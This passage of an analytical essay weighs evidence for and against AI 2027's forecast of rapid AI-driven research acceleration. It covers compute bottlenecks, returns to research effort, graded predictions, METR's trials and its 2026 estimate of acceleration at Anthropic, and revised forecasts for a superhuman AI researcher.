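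With ρ at −0.2, the formula gives a multiplier of 10x for 900 times the labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey-based methods give about the same before they add the effect of talent, so their multiplier for the SAR already allows for a substantial compute bottleneck. With equal weights, their later multiplier of 250x is possible only if ρ is above about −0.13, and 2,000x only if it is above −0.09. If ρ is lower, better researchers have to make each experiment more valuable, which has the same effect as adding chips. Greenblatt thought that much better research taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of compute over 100 times more useful. He extrapolated from a tenfold gap he assumed between the median and best employees.

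A commenter on Newman's follow-up gave another reason to expect large speedups. An AI company with OpenAI's chips but only 300 employees, all mediocre and 100 times slower, would fall far behind, so the commenter argued that the reverse change should put a company far ahead. But the two effects may differ in size. Under the formula, at −0.2, cutting labour a hundredfold slows progress about 17 times, while raising it a hundredfold speeds progress up only about 6 times.

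In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the trade-off between labour and compute in AI companies. They estimated staff numbers, wages, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 yearly observations. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. This implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute are substitutes and there is no ceiling.

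The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu assumed that research needs experiments close in size to the largest models. Compute had become cheaper, but the models had grown so much that each such experiment cost more. Under this assumption, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

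The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, and assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. That assumption is a bigger problem for the second version, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. On the other hand, adding the size of the largest models changed the first version's answer, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

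Forethought argues that large experiments can't be the real bottleneck, since the number the world could run fell over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. Researchers learned from smaller experiments instead. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments makes no difference to the outcome. AIs would escape the limit only if they kept getting better at extrapolating.

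### Diminishing returns

Even with enough compute, the feedback loop can weaken because ideas get harder to find. Forecasters summarise this with *r*, the number of times AI research ability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the gains from each round of research more than offset the greater difficulty of the next, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

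Kokotajlo and Lifland arrive at an *r* of about 4 from two guesses and a survey. In their forecast, the step from the median researcher to the best adds 5 years of research to the first 10, or 0.58 of a doubling. Their survey suggests that this step makes research about 5 times more productive, or 2.3 doublings, and 2.3 ÷ 0.58 is about 4. If the step took 10 years, *r* would be 2.3. Their 80% interval for the step, 1 to 25 years, gives values of *r* from about 17 down to 1.3. The step would have to take 40 years for *r* to be 1.

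Tom Davidson, whose survey AI 2027 used for the SAR's multiplier, put *r* at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2. He starts from how much less compute newer algorithms need to match an older AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland would rather measure how much more compute older algorithms would need to match a newer AI, which could be a far larger number, or infinite. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess programs. Davidson doubles *r* to allow for new abilities, but they think that is too little. They also say that progress is harder to measure their way, and that the disagreement is mostly a matter of intuition.

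Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch think *r* is probably near or below 1 once it accounts for the need for experiments and data. Even if it starts higher, they expect it to drop below 1 before efficiency has improved tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that *r* will fall, but they think it starts higher and will stay well above 1 for the period that matters. They have no separate measurement to support this.

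The more recent *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) suggests that a single *r* leaves out part of the problem. The usual models imply that enough first-year students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both, because the tasks left to people limit overall progress unless capability improves, and the same compute has to cover more and more tasks if efficiency doesn't improve too.

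Tadepalli estimates from data on recent progress that returns are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). This gives some support to Kokotajlo and Lifland's view that new abilities bring large returns, though Tadepalli measures capability differently. But high returns on capability can't make up for low returns on efficiency, and Tadepalli's efficiency estimate is close to Davidson's 1.2. An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and the outcome depends more on the rate of efficiency progress than on everything else combined. Estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and including it could lower the odds of an explosion.

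Greenblatt takes a position between AI 2027 and its critics. He thinks its multipliers are too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. These errors would partly cancel, because the forecast divides the human-only times by the multipliers. For the step from the SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher, multipliers a third as large and a human-only time half as long would give a little over five months instead of three and a half. Greenblatt expects a somewhat slower takeoff than AI 2027 forecasts, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

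## What has been measured since publication

### Progress against the scenario's dates

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their AI 2027 predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1x meant that reality was keeping up with the scenario and 0.5x that it was moving half as fast. They then grouped the predictions into categories before averaging. Different ways of averaging put overall progress at between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace, and they reported roughly 65%. Without the grouping, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, but they thought these figures were a worse guide.

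Individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, while AI 2027 predicted 85%. The length of coding task that AIs can complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04x the pace of a central run of AI 2027's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66x the pace of the curve AI 2027 published, which contained an error.

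The authors estimated that AI's help with software research was at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate for early 2025. As a result, their figure for the end of that year was about where the scenario had begun. The 65% average is therefore weak evidence about the feedback loop.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that spans 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

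In July they raised the 65% to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and how they were averaged. The August comparison left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the slow SWE-bench result, so part of the rise may come from the change in which predictions were counted.

### Trials and surveys of programmers

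METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has run trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, randomly assigning whether experienced open-source developers may use AI on each task. In the first trial, in early 2025, developers took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models probably make developers faster, but that its method had become unreliable.

The second trial found speedups of 1.04x to 1.2x, and METR thinks this is probably a lower bound. Developers held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most, because they might have to do them without it, and some keen users of AI did not take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

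Surveys probably err in the other direction. Staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, raised their estimates of AI's coding speedup from 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to April 2026. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report's staff survey was little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the questions and their framing, and noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In August Kokotajlo put the coding speedup at 2x, half the Anthropic staff's latest estimate. Greenblatt had privately put the speedup for all labour in AI research at 1.7x.

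The amount of code a company produces is also hard to interpret. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer the speedup from the rise in code output that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and nothing could replace the other half, they could only double their code output, even if coding came to take no time. A larger rise would suggest that they are using easily written code in place of other work. One reader replied that easier coding let people test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

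### The authors' forecasts up to August 2026

In a 2025 critique of AI 2027's original timelines model, the blogger titotal argued that the AI speedups it assumed before the superhuman coder did not fit the recent past. The AI Futures Model replaced it in December 2025 and put full coding automation three to five years later than the original had, partly because it assumed smaller early speedups.

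The new model forecasts an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. The leading company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median date was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Updates in April and August moved the dates earlier. Lifland and colleagues reported that by August the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, and January 2030 for Lifland.

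A simplified version of the August model shows how these dates depend on the current speedup. Kokotajlo started from a coding speedup of 2x and assumed that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months and that an automated coder would give a 20x speedup. The speedup minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. On the same assumptions, the speedup in November 2026 would have been about 2.5x.

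### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a much larger estimate for one company, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3x or 3x.

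The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models' scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data give 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from every developer gives 1.4x. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

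METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, where researchers described only "signs of life". In AI 2027's scenario, by contrast, most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027.

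Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Ajeya Cotra noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had also redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

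Anthropic's own estimate was similar but less prominent. The company wrote in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

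### What a pace of 1.7x implies

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures as a 1.7x speedup due to AI. Counting 80% of the measured 90% increase gives 1.72 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), and counting 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale gives 1.74 (2^0.8).

This speedup applies to overall progress, so AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more. In AI 2027's approximation, algorithmic progress supplies half of overall progress, so an overall pace of 1.7x requires a multiplier of 2.4 on algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress also depends on compute for testing researchers' ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to grow by a factor of 2.4 squared, or about 5.8.

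Cotra similarly calculates that doubling overall progress would require algorithmic progress to run about two to three times faster, which would take four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed after several months is higher, perhaps 10x. Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each calendar day, which a company probably couldn't achieve by hiring any number of people.

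Anthropic's staff now informally report that the company's internal models speed them up by about 12x, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to 10x. The agreement is less impressive because the staff's April estimate was far higher than outside estimates. If they still overstate their speedup by a factor of two, the true figure is about 6x, which is enough for an overall pace of 1.7x but not for Cotra's doubling.

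Lifland and colleagues put the 1.7x pace five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario's own conversion gives a shorter lead. Its multiplier is 2 with the last version of Agent-1 and 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027, so it passes 2.4 two or three months after METR's measurement. Either lead would reverse February's assessment, which found this part of the forecast furthest behind.

### Other explanations and other companies

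The speedup surprised people who follow the subject closely. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions, the August version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7x or more by November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Such a large miss could mean that the forecasters were too cautious, or that AI is not the main cause of the faster progress.

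In a November 2026 comment in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that training models to reason, rather than using coding agents, may explain why Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents for that, since they were not good enough at the time. Anthropic may have got the same gain later. If so, each company's progress sped up once and then continued at a steady rate.

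Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. In April, Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. METR's lower figure for all developers also fits one company catching up, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. METR disagrees about the cause of the current pace, but its reasons are redacted.

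The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Mowshowitz writes that, using only public models, one can argue that progress jumped once when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Including the company's unreleased models rules out a single jump with no change in the rate. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times faster than before also fits the data quite well. Such a jump could come from building a larger model once and would not have to happen again.

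Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that there is still a case for a fast takeoff even if AI contributed little to the acceleration in progress. If progress sped up without much more research effort, each unit of effort must have produced more improvement, which is evidence for a higher *r*, the returns to research effort. If AI did cause most of the acceleration, the evidence supports only a slightly higher *r*.

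Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its overall progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment. Critics had expected AI to write most of the code without making the whole research process much faster.

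By late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports this but gives no figure for a speedup. The remark could reflect a change since October or a looser description of the same help. The October report is better evidence of how fast the company was moving because it was based on measurements.

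### The forecasts of November 2026

On November 10, five days after METR's report, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. All its authors shared this forecast. Kokotajlo had been the most aggressive of them, with a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

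Under their current definition, which differs from the one in AI 2027, a company has an SAR when it would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The definition does not specify a thirtyfold speed advantage or a number of agents, so the new forecast does not directly test the scenario's August 2027 date.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive:

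| Method | Arrival of an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speedup per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Running the AI Futures Model with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

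The AI Futures Model gives the earliest date, partly because it lets automation speed up progress further. It also usually assumes that AI's research taste was already high in September 2026, matching a median researcher's in the median case. Its date moves later if the speedup in May 2026 was only 1.2x, because that implies slower growth than the model usually produces when the speedup reaches 1.7x in November.

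The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and METR's report was described as the biggest source of evidence. If Anthropic has mainly had a late, one-off gain from reasoning models, several of the estimates would be too early for the same reason.

### Training runs and experiments

AI seems to have progressed with much smaller training runs than the scenario expected. In the scenario, OpenBrain trains Agent-1 with about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had completed a run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. They were very unsure because companies disclose so little. They judged that other kinds of compute growth were mostly on pace.

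In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than a fortieth of Agent-1's training run. Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

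If so, AI 2027 may have given training compute too much weight. Suppose algorithmic progress supplies 80% of overall progress rather than half. An overall pace of 1.7x would then require a progress multiplier of about 1.9, and about 3.5 times the labour rather than 5.8. AI would be helping researchers less today than the usual calculation implies. But later improvements would have a larger effect, since a multiplier of 10 would make overall progress about 8 times as fast, rather than 5.5.

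AI research can need a lot of compute even when training runs are small. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies also need it to run experiments. A company could use far more compute working out how to train its final model than it uses to train it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the details of METR's analysis are redacted.

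METR's estimate is evidence against the strictest theories of compute bottlenecks. Davidson argues that extra labour could not have roughly doubled progress if fixed compute were already a tight limit. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights and fixed compute, no amount of extra labour can produce a multiplier of 2.4 if ρ is below about −0.8, and some economists' estimates of ρ are lower.

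Weaker bottlenecks remain possible. Reaching a multiplier of 2.4 takes 5.8 times the labour if ρ is 0, 6.9 times if it is −0.2, and 9.3 times if it is −0.4. Estimates of the actual increase in labour are too rough to tell these cases apart. They differ greatly later on, however, because a ρ of −0.4 would cap the multiplier at 5.7.

Davidson had always thought that a bottleneck that appears later was the most plausible kind, and so updated only slightly on this point. Some algorithms may also show their value only in larger training runs. If much algorithmic progress depends on such algorithms, AI researchers would find fewer improvements once a company could no longer make its runs larger.
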